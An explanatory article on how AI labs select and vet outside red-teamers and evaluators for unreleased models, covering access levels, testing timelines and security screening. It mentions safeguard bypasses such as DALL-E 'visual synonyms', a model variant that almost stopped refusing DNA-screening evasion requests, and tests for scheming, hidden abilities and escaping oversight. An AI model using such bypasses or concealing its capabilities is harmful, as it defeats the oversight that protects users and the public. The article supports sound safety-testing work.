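# Choosing outside red-teamers for unreleased AI models: security vetting and diversity of viewpoint

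## What outside red-teamers do and why labs must choose among them

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary or a harmful user to find its flaws. The companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called labs, do a lot of it with their own staff. They also bring in outside red-teamers, often before a model is released, and must choose whom to bring in.

Suppose a lab is three weeks from launching a model and has one seat left on its outside red team. Two people want the seat. One is a biosecurity specialist who tested the lab's last two models and knows half the safety team. She holds a security clearance, which means a government has formally decided that she may see classified information. The other is a sociologist in another country who studies how small clinics use chatbots. Nobody at the lab has met him, but his proposal lists several tests that had not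 occurred to anyone on staff. The specialist is the safer choice for protecting the model and its secrets. The sociologist may find something she would miss, or he may find nothing, and checking who he is will take up some of the three weeks.

Labs can rarely accept everyone who offers to red-team a model. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, say the work takes a lot of money and staff time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that a lab may have no one with the time or experience to set up the protections that deeper access requires.

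### Red-teaming and its relatives

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red-teaming from military war games through cybersecurity, and notes that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew of the practice unless they came from one of those two fields. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which Ahmad and colleagues quote, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", and added that testers often work under controlled conditions and alongside the system's developer. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, emphasizes imitating real attacks against a whole product rather than scoring the model inside it.

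A red-teamer types requests, uploads images, speaks to the model, or writes code that does these things many times. For each problem, the tester records the input, the output, the kind of harm and how serious they judge it to be. A typical finding is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do something its safeguards (trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs) should prevent.

Several other kinds of outside testing resemble red-teaming but need different people. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not anyone is attacking it. It is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, distinguishes red-teaming exercises from benchmarks, which others should be able to repeat and use to compare models.

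Expert probing relies on specialists' judgement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, for the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of specialists tried out biology scenarios they had devised, from start to finish, and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. In a methodology review, outsiders examine the lab's work without testing the model themselves. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss, it trained a copy towards harmful uses to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. Few organisations outside the big labs could have repeated that experiment, so outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the method and results, and some of their recommendations changed the final procedure.

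*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" to mean a review of a company's safety and security practices as well as its models. The newest related practice is the embedded assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who work inside the developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

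These categories overlap, and usage varies even within one company. OpenAI's 2025 post reserves the term "red-teaming" for detailed stress tests of safeguards. A year earlier, Ahmad and colleagues had also applied it to scientists' assessments of what the o1 models could do in biology. "Outside tester" is a more convenient term for anyone in these roles, since the argument over whom to let in is much the same for all of them. The differences between roles still affect the choice, because someone who reviews a lab's statistics may never need to use the model, while someone looking for jailbreaks needs it for days.

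### Four purposes and the people they call for

Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons for bringing in outsiders, but do not rank them. One team probably can't serve all four equally well, and they do not say that it can.

One reason labs use outside red-teamers is to discover new risks. People testing GPT-4o's speech functions found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. A benchmark was unlikely to catch this, because someone has to think of a problem before anyone can write a test for it. To find such problems, a lab wants people whose habits and expectations differ from those of its engineers, and loose instructions work best.

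Stress-testing safeguards is a different job. It calls for a patient and inventive attacker, and a doctorate in virology doesn't help. Red-teamers working on the DALL-E image generators, for example, got round the ban on sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", descriptions of permitted things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.

Outside red-teaming adds a great deal when the purpose is to bring in expertise. Scientists judged how well the o1 models could devise biological experiment protocols, and few people outside the field could have told a workable protocol from one that only looked plausible. Ahmad and colleagues also count knowledge of regional politics and cultural context as expertise, alongside law and medicine, so a lab that looks only for scientists will overlook other relevant experts.

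The remaining purpose is independent assessment, which OpenAI says strengthens trust in the results by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. This purpose calls for testers without ties to the lab, so a mediocre tester who has none may serve it better than a brilliant one who hopes the lab will hire them again.

The biosecurity specialist is an excellent choice for expertise but a doubtful one for independent assessment, since she has worked with the lab twice and may want to do so again. The sociologist seems the best choice for discovery, and neither of them is an obvious choice for breaking safeguards.

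The most important purpose varies by model. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own and seek power. For DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading images and bias in how pictures represent people. Ahmad and colleagues say that internal teams generally choose the first areas to test, because they see the early results, and that outsiders then refine or widen the list. This order is sensible, but a lab that recruits to fit its own list has nobody assigned to a risk missing from it, unless someone on the team happens to think more widely than the brief. This is one reason why *Reality Check* (2025) recommends diverse backgrounds as well as domain expertise, and treats testing by the general public as a complement to testing by experts. In July 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026)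 introduced a similar effort by Microsoft, an alliance of universities, researchers and regional experts.

### What a tester can reach

How much any of these people can find depends on their level of access to the model. Charnock and colleagues sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. To see what each allows, suppose a tester suspects that a model is more capable in virology than its answers show.

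A red-teamer with black-box access can question the model and read its replies. Sometimes she can also see its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If the reasoning reaches the correct answer but the reply leaves it out, she has evidence that the model withheld it.

Grey-box access gives her a limited view of the internals. She can read log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word, and check whether the correct answer was a close second. She may also be able to fine-tune the model, training it a little further on her own examples, to see whether a hidden ability appears.

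With white-box access, a red-teamer can inspect the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes, and look for a pattern that goes with concealment. She can also change those numbers and see how the model's answers change. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

The time outside red-teamers get limits their work as much as the depth of their access does. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A short window presumably favours people who already know the lab's tools, since newcomers may spend the first days learning them.

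Labs worry about these risks far more with an unreleased model than with a public one. Testers of a public model usually get little that paying customers lack, but early testers may see abilities that no competitor knows about, in a model whose safeguards are unfinished or absent. Ahmad and colleagues point out that early access can also give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. Testing can also produce information hazards, which are true findings that could help someone do harm if they spread. A jailbreak found on a checkpoint, or interim version, may still work when the model launches.

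Helpful-only models are even more sensitive. Labs train these versions to answer any request, including harmful ones, so that testers can measure what the model can do without being blocked by refusals. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who wants help with a cyberattack and simply asks for it. Yet their taxonomy places helpful-only models under black-box access, because the tester still sees only inputs and outputs. Depth of access is therefore a poor guide to danger. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which came out of a Google-supported project and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, reaches a similar view. It describes the risk as a gradient, on which seemingly harmless kinds of access can lead to more serious ones.

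The more sensitive part of outside red-teamers' work is growing. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would let outside groups assess models during training as well as before launch. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had named no partner and set no access terms.

### Three filters between a candidate and a seat

A lab protects itself in three ways when it picks testers, and people often lump them together as "security".

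Vetting means checking a person or organisation before giving them access. Checks range from looking at an identity document to a government background investigation. Vetting tends to exclude people whose records are hard for the lab to check because they live abroad, work alone or have no institution to vouch for them.

Confidentiality terms exclude another group of candidates. OpenAI has its outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish about the work. Its principles for assessors also allow time to fix the problems they find before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Many researchers accept such terms, but those whose living or reputation depends on publishing freely may not, even if they could pass any background check.

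Familiarity is a less visible filter because it needs no rule. Labs invite people they know, or people whom those people recommend, so a trustworthy candidate who is willing to sign any agreement may never hear about an opening.

These filters narrow the range of views when people who see things differently are less likely to pass, and the effect compounds with each filter. Rejecting half of all applicants at random would shrink the team but leave the mix about the same. Suppose instead that there are 100 capable candidates, of whom 80 resemble the lab's own staff in training and outlook and 20 do not. If each of the three filters independently passes 80% of the first group and 50% of the second, about 41 of the 80 remain (80 × 0.8³) and two or three of the 20 (20 × 0.5³). The unusual candidates fall from a fifth of the pool to about 6%. These pass rates are invented, and nobody seems to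 have published real ones. In practice the filters also overlap, since a person the lab already knows is easier to vet, so the true loss could be smaller or larger.

How much security conflicts with diversity of viewpoint depends on how often people with different outlooks are also hard to vet, unwilling to sign a confidentiality agreement, or unknown to the lab. A lab can also relax one filter without relaxing the others. For example, it could advertise red-teaming positions openly while keeping its background check just as strict.

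### Independence and viewpoint diversity

People often confuse independence with viewpoint diversity when they argue about outside testers. A tester is independent if they can choose methods, reach conclusions and report them without needing the lab's favour. Viewpoint diversity is how much the testers, as a group, differ in discipline, culture, politics, method and assumptions about what could go wrong.

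A team can be diverse without being independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and the published record shows no case of Kenya running a model itself. The Kenyan researchers added a perspective the exercise would otherwise have lacked, but they did not control the testing. Adan and colleagues note that this division of work does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone. By their demanding standard, an independent evaluator must be free of undue influence from the developer and from whoever supplies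 the computing power and model access, and must be able to repeat the tests and keep the work going over time.

Testers can also be independent of the labs and still share the same viewpoint. Five testers from an organisation that takes no money from any lab might all have trained in machine learning at the same few universities and worry about the same two or three catastrophes. They could all miss the same flaw, and disclosure rules will not reveal the problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) makes the related point that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts of interest, while political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain.

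Independence and diversity need different remedies. In their work on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on a developer for future work or grow close to its staff. The term trusted-insider bias covers both this and a tendency to look where the lab looks. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, requiring a cooling-off period before an evaluator takes a job with the developer, and disclosing ties. They advise against excluding everyone with a past connection, because so few people have the skills. These measures protect independence, but rotation will do little for diversity if the replacements come from the same small pool.

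### When the lab does not have to choose

Sometimes the best specialist comes from outside the lab's usual circle and still passes every check. For example, a virologist at a university the lab has never dealt with may have a clean record, accept the contract and work in a way that nobody on staff does. The lab should choose her, and would miss her only if nobody thought to ask her.

In other cases, the lab doesn't have to choose between testers, because the test does not need the sensitive model. The sociologist could learn much of what he wants to know about clinics from the public product, which Ahmad and colleagues describe as the only version that fully represents the safeguards in real use. But he would then report only after users already have it. If the lab has room for a second tester, it could also give the specialist the helpful-only model and the sociologist a checkpoint with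 its safeguards on.

That leaves a smaller set of hard cases, in which answering a question requires testing an unreleased or helpful-only model, and the person most likely to ask it is someone the lab cannot vet in time, someone who will not sign a confidentiality agreement, or someone the lab never thought of.

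## How AI labs select outside testers today

Lab staff make much of the choice before they consider any candidates, by deciding what to test. OpenAI begins with threat modelling, which means working out who might do what harm with a model, and to whom. According to Ahmad and colleagues, staff draw on early test results, problems with earlier models and the uses they expect, then look for people to match. For the o1 models, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists jailbreaks, requests for help with planning real-world attacks, the natural sciences, and broader topics such as the models' ability to do AI research. That choice of areas would have left little room for a sociologist who studies clinics.

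### The open call of 2023

In 2023 OpenAI invited applications to a Red Teaming Network to find experts it did not already know. The network would give it a standing list of people to call on, instead of starting a new search before every major launch. OpenAI listed 26 fields, including chemistry, anthropology, child safety and steganography (hiding messages inside other content), and did not require applicants to have experience with AI.

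OpenAI prioritized a wide range of locations and fields when choosing testers. It wanted people with proven expertise, enthusiasm for AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also looked for varied backgrounds, members of under-represented groups and fluency in more than one language. Technical ability was optional. The listed fields included sociology and healthcare, and testers could contribute as little as five hours a year, so a sociologist would have had a good chance of being selected.

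After admitting people to the network, OpenAI chose among them for each project according to "the right fit", and said it would emphasize new perspectives in later campaigns. Some projects involved models that were already released, so a member might never see an unreleased one. The choice of members for each project matters more for security than admission to the network, but OpenAI said much less about how it would make that choice.

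The criteria can also conflict. Many people with proven expertise in AI risk have research or business interests in the models, so a strict ban on conflicts of interest would exclude some of the best candidates. OpenAI did not explain in the call how it would weigh the criteria.

Applications closed on 1 December 2023, though OpenAI said it might reopen them. The call for applications is good evidence of whom OpenAI wanted, but it came before any selection, so it is not evidence of whom OpenAI admitted or later asked to test anything.

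A year later, Ahmad and colleagues suggested that the ideal team may vary by professional background, education, gender, age, location and languages spoken. They also wanted testers with "diverse perspectives and worldviews", but none of their six examples measures a worldview directly, so a team could vary on all of them and still agree about what is likely to go wrong.

### From individuals to organisations

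OpenAI's November 2025 account of outside testing is mostly about organisations. It describes three forms of work, each drawing on different people. In independent evaluations, outside groups use their own methods to assess a particular capability. Before GPT-5 launched, these evaluations covered long unsupervised tasks, scheming, attempts to escape oversight, planning laboratory work, and hacking. Methodology reviews draw on people who can judge an experiment, and expert probing draws on individual specialists.

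OpenAI says effective outside evaluation takes specialised expertise, stable funding and rigorous methods. It supports "a diverse group of qualified assessor organizations", but does not mention geography or language when it describes them. It offers all of them payment or help with the cost of using its models, regardless of their findings, though some decline the money.

OpenAI also still runs red-teaming campaigns with outside experts. But a lone researcher would struggle to meet the stable funding criterion, and OpenAI values "sustained relationships" with its assessors. That preference is understandable, because a group that has done the work before needs less checking and less help. As a result, familiarity probably counts for a good deal in choosing assessors, although the 2023 call tried to make it less important.

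### Which version each tester gets

By default, OpenAI gives its assessors a model it intends to release, and it supplies more sensitive versions when a test requires them. Groups working on cybersecurity and biology tested GPT-5 with and without safeguards. Several others could read its chain of thought to check whether it was scheming or hiding its abilities. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards off.

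These versions have drawbacks besides the danger. Ahmad and colleagues note that a lab may have to build them specially, that early ones can be hard to use, and that the test results may be out of date by launch.

The version of a model that testers receive can greatly affect their results, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, received several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra. To guard against biological misuse, OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate classifiers that block them. One SecureBio benchmark measures whether a model will help someone evade the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to orders. With all production safeguards on, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request. With the classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1%, although earlier pre-release models had refused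 100%.

The model itself had almost stopped refusing this task, and the classifiers hid the failure. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every time.

A tester with only the production version would have found nothing wrong. The flaw was still worth fixing, because an attacker might get around the classifiers and OpenAI might turn them off for trusted users. Only the testers to whom a lab gives its most sensitive versions can find flaws like this one.

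### How long testers get

Several labs and testers have disclosed how long outside testing lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these periods up to April 2026. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries may contain mistakes. The table shows a selection from that collection, plus SecureBio's dates for GPT-6.2 Astra.

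| Model and release date | Tester | Disclosed period |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 28 days from first access to release, with three weeks of testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
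| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report |

These figures may not be typical, because many models had outside tests of undisclosed length. They also measure slightly different things, since a tester may have access to a model for a week without working on it all week. For o3 and o4-mini, the two parties to the test described its length differently, which readers can see only because both published their figures.

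METR's access to GPT-5 began 20 weekdays before the launch, exactly the minimum in the European code of practice. All the other periods in the table are shorter, including the 15 weekdays SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra before its final report.

Campaigns with individual red-teamers have sometimes started much earlier. OpenAI began recruiting experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch, and red-teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before its release. How long any one person had access is unknown.

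A short testing period favors outside testers who have already built their tests. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra within four days, and having its benchmarks ready no doubt helped. Apollo Research received its first Claude Opus 4.6 checkpoint 12 days before the launch and decided against a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Someone with a new idea for a test is likely to have the same problem. The sociologist's proposal lists several tests that nobody has built yet, and if the lab gives him a week, he may not finish even one.

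### How the choice of team affects the findings

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. It found three kinds of team: hand-picked experts, crowds recruited online or at a live event, and language models that attack other models.

Crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. Some kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so risks that take more effort to expose may have gone untested. Experts had more time and explored their chosen risks in more detail. In two of the cases, their testing ran for six or seven months. But the risks they chose depended partly on which experts the lab had picked.

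The experts had more time and fewer restrictions than the crowds, so the comparison doesn't show whether expertise or resources made the difference. Feffer and colleagues point out that none of the six exercises gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and plenty of resources. They think such a crowd might explore a wider range of risks, though it would need specialists to judge what it found.

They also doubt that a team's findings will have much effect on a release. Internal testers may never recommend blocking a release because they have a conflict of interest, and outsiders who would recommend it often lack the power to block it. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold the model. This pattern is not reassuring, although six cases are a small sample and are known mainly from what companies chose to publish.

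Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for anyone planning a red-teaming exercise. Several concern the team: why the organisers included some people and excluded others, how alike the members are, how many come from inside the company, what expertise they have, and what they might overlook. The same questions are also useful for reading a system card, the document a lab publishes about a model's safety tests.

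### What system cards disclose about testers

OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, choosing them for their research or experience in particular areas of risk. In the model's 2023 system card, it acknowledged that this favoured people with a lot of higher education or industry experience, and that the testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. It said the selection had probably influenced how they interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values.

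For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI reported more than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries. The group seems to have been more international than the one for GPT-4, perhaps because of the open call. But the number of countries doesn't show how evenly the testers were spread among them, since a team of 100 from 29 countries could include 72 people from one country and one from each of the others.

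In its newest system cards, OpenAI tends to identify outside testers by organisation. Section headings in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) name the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI's summary of the model's resistance to jailbreaks credits "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" without naming the outside testers. The GPT-6.2 card, as quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), names Sequitur Research, which tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out. It also mentions "seven academics" who supplied unpublished results for another test, but the quoted passage gives no further details about them.

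Readers learn little about viewpoint diversity from an organisation's name, but they can use it to look for other evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily confirm the 29 countries, whereas SecureBio has published its own dates, methods and results, which anyone can compare with OpenAI's account. An ideal card would name the organisations and also describe the team's fields, countries and languages, which it could do without identifying individuals who prefer to stay anonymous.

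### What other labs disclose

Anthropic arranges outside testing in several ways. Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, went through internal red-teaming and an outside bug bounty, a programme that pays people for valid flaws. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests), according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. That figure doesn't show how many people took part. Anthropic also let some customers run their own tests on Fable 5 before the release, and has since announced closer work with the US government on pre-release testing.

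According to miclchen, Google DeepMind disclosed that outside groups had black-box access to Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024. miclchen also lists Microsoft's AI Red Team, which spent several weeks testing OpenAI's GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, but notes that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so it is a poor example of an independent tester.

### Programmes for vetted users

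Labs also vet people who want to use their most capable models, and these users are easily confused with testers. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic offered it to "a small number of trusted partners", beginning with members of Project Glasswing, a group that includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google. For a later version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic limits direct access to "vetted individuals and organizations". Applicants cannot tell from words like "trusted" and "vetted" what they would have to prove.

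Members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme will eventually get functions of GPT-6 Astra that other users cannot use, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* compares Daybreak and Glasswing with Google's programme for vetted cyber defenders, and concludes that all three companies now withhold their strongest cyber configurations from general release.

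Members of these programmes seem mainly to use the models in their own work. They may come across flaws, but a lab that relies on them to find flaws will often hear about one only after release. Some members also influence how labs judge flaws. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a shared standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The three named partners are big technology companies that develop advanced AI models themselves, so their outlook is probably not very different from Anthropic's.

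Access programmes could still make it easier to choose testers, because a lab that has vetted someone as a user has already done part of the work of vetting them as a red-teamer. But recruiting from among people who joined to do cybersecurity work would mostly add more cybersecurity specialists to the pool.

### What labs commit to

Many labs publish a safety framework that sets out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the company commits to having third parties look for unknown risks through open-ended red-teaming. Amazon scored 10%, which means its framework barely touches on the idea, and the other eleven companies scored zero.

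The table gives scores for seven of the companies on this and three related criteria.

| Company | Open-ended red-teaming by third parties | Third-party vetting of test protocols | Third-party replication of capability tests | Use of external auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Amazon | 10% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
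| Meta | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Companies are more willing to promise that outsiders will check known risks than that they will look for new ones. This is unfortunate for anyone who wants more varied testers, because an unusual background seems most likely to help with unfamiliar risks. All twelve companies also scored zero for committing not to interfere with what outside evaluators find.

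Outside red-teaming itself has broad support. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, cited by Feffer and colleagues, 98% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks promise, and a company may do more than it promises. OpenAI scored zero even though it brought in outside red-teamers for GPT-4o. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper but got no credit for it because its framework did not include the practice. The scores also apply to a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

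A company may also do less than it promises. xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

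## What security vetting can and cannot screen out

Before a lab decides how closely to check its outside testers, it needs to know what could go wrong. A spy could copy the model. An academic could carelessly leave a file of working jailbreaks in a shared folder, and even a careful tester could have a password stolen. Background checks help a lot with some of these problems and very little with others.

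### Seven threats from outside access

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories. In model theft, an adversary gets a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, or by distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers to a great many questions. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a lab trained its model to build a similar one. Model manipulation means altering the model, for example by planting a backdoor, so that it misbehaves for everyone who uses it afterwards.

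Safety bypass covers jailbreaks and similar tricks, which leave the model unchanged. Accidental exposure is an unintended leak. The last two categories, credential compromise (someone gets hold of a tester's login) and access persistence (an account still works after testing ends), can make any of the others worse.

Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each type of access contributes to each threat. The table shows their ratings for five of the types, with a dash where they gave none.

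| Threat | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals | Seeing evaluation data and results | Reaching the computing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Low |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
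| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access persistence | Medium | – | High | – | High |

A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without this type of access, not that the attack is likely or would do great damage. Querying rates high for safety bypass largely because nobody can jailbreak a model without giving it some input. Taking all the threats together, Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access, and querying and evaluation results the least risky.

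The matrix is probably more useful as a checklist than as a measure of risk. Many of its ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They also say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Several of their examples come from outside third-party testing. For instance, on distillation they cite OpenAI's statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have queried its models on a large scale, which any customer could attempt. Google supported the project and decides who may test its own models, although the disclaimer says the views are not necessarily the company's.

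Accidental exposure of evaluation results has a high rating because those results can include working jailbreaks, gaps in the safeguards and descriptions of what the model could help an attacker do. A tester creates these information hazards by doing the job well, and she still knows what she found after the lab closes her account. How long the hazard lasts depends on the finding. A jailbreak that relies on one odd phrase is little use once the lab has fixed it, while a general method may also work on the next model.

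### What each check examines

The simplest check is an identity check, in which the lab or a company it hires compares a passport with the person holding it, often over video. This stops impostors and gives the lab someone to hold responsible if things go wrong, but it doesn't show what the person intends to do.

An employment check confirms that applicants work where they claim to, usually by contacting the employer or university. It screens out people who invent a career, but freelancers and hobbyists can also fail it without having done anything wrong.

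A lab checks for conflicts of interest by asking applicants about their funding, shares, other clients and plans to start a company. This check is the most relevant to competitors, whom Hurel and colleagues list with state-sponsored groups as the main actors behind model theft. Much of it depends on applicants answering honestly.

Sanctions screening compares names with government lists of people and organisations that companies are barred from dealing with. Common names produce false matches, which someone has to resolve. Nationality screening is even cruder. Most of the people it excludes have no connection to any spy agency, and a government that wants a spy on a red team can recruit someone of an accepted nationality. Nationality screening is also hard to apply to whole organisations because development teams are "inherently international", as one software executive told SC Magazine UK.

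A lab could probably complete all of these checks within days, though none of them goes very deep. A security clearance goes much deeper, but a lab can't simply order one. In the United States, a government agency has to sponsor the applicant, and the process then has five steps:

1. The applicant fills in a long form about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record.
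2. Officials may make a preliminary decision from the form, fingerprints and some automated searches, so that the person can start work while the rest continues.
3. Investigators check records, including credit, citizenship and FBI files. For higher clearances they also interview the applicant and people who know them.
4. An adjudicator weighs the results against national guidelines and decides whether the person may see classified information.
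5. Automated searches continue for as long as the person holds the clearance, and officials look into any alerts.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts most of these investigations. The table shows its prices from 1 October 2026 (DCSA, 2025) and the average waits for defence contractors' employees in mid-2026, as reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances.

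| | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation for an agency outside the Defense Department | $455 | $5,890 |
| Investigation and decision for the Defense Department | $735 | $6,240 |
| Initiation | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total wait | 197 days | 243 days |

A large lab could easily afford the few thousand dollars a Top Secret clearance costs, but the eight-month wait might be a problem. That is more than eight times as long as METR had with GPT-5 before its release. A lab that wants cleared testers at short notice therefore has to choose people who already have clearances, most of whom got them through government or defence work.

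Other figures for the wait are lower. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees US vetting reform, puts investigations for the highest-risk posts at 60 days in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), but that figure covers only the fastest 90% of cases and leaves out adjudication. The council also estimates that about 80% of people going through US government vetting can start work before the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Official records of waiting times have been unreliable before. A 2023 review cited by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found inaccurate records at several of the seven intelligence organisations it covered.

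Britain's comparable levels are Security Check, which normally requires about five years' residence in the country, and Developed Vetting, which normally requires about ten. A researcher who moved to London two years ago may therefore be ruled out before the interview.

### Whom vetting turns away

Foreign ties cause the most obvious difficulty. Normally, only US citizens can hold a US clearance. Dual nationality doesn't disqualify an American, but relatives, property or long stays abroad give investigators more to check. DCSA charges an extra $990 for overseas coverage, which more than triples the basic price of a Secret investigation. The Defense Department also pays for a separate screening when an applicant's form shows foreign ties. Agencies may therefore quietly prefer candidates without foreign ties, who cost less to investigate and may be cleared sooner.

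The US guidelines treat breaking into computer systems without permission as a reason for concern, along with illegal drug use and unpaid debts. A person who spent her teens breaking into networks might be excellent at finding jailbreaks but struggle to pass a background investigation. Many such people never apply because they expect to fail. Some activists don't apply because they object to giving a government a list of their friends and foreign contacts. Nobody knows how many capable testers labs lose this way, because people who never apply leave no record.

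Suppose 1,000 people apply to test a model and 2 of them mean harm. The lab's check catches half of the bad actors and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest applicants, so on average it stops 1 bad actor and turns away about 50 honest people. If the lab then picks 20 testers at random from those who passed, the chance that the team includes a bad actor is about 2%, compared with about 4% without the check.

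Halving that risk may well justify losing 50 candidates if testers will receive the weights, but the loss is harder to justify if they will only use a chat window. Those candidates are also unlikely to be a random sample, because people with foreign ties or patchy records are easier to reject by mistake.

### Spies with clearances

Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI both held high-level clearances while they sold secrets to Moscow. Ames began in 1985, more than 20 years after he joined the agency, and passed two polygraph tests before his arrest in 1994. Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976, started spying about three years later, and continued on and off until he was caught in 2001.

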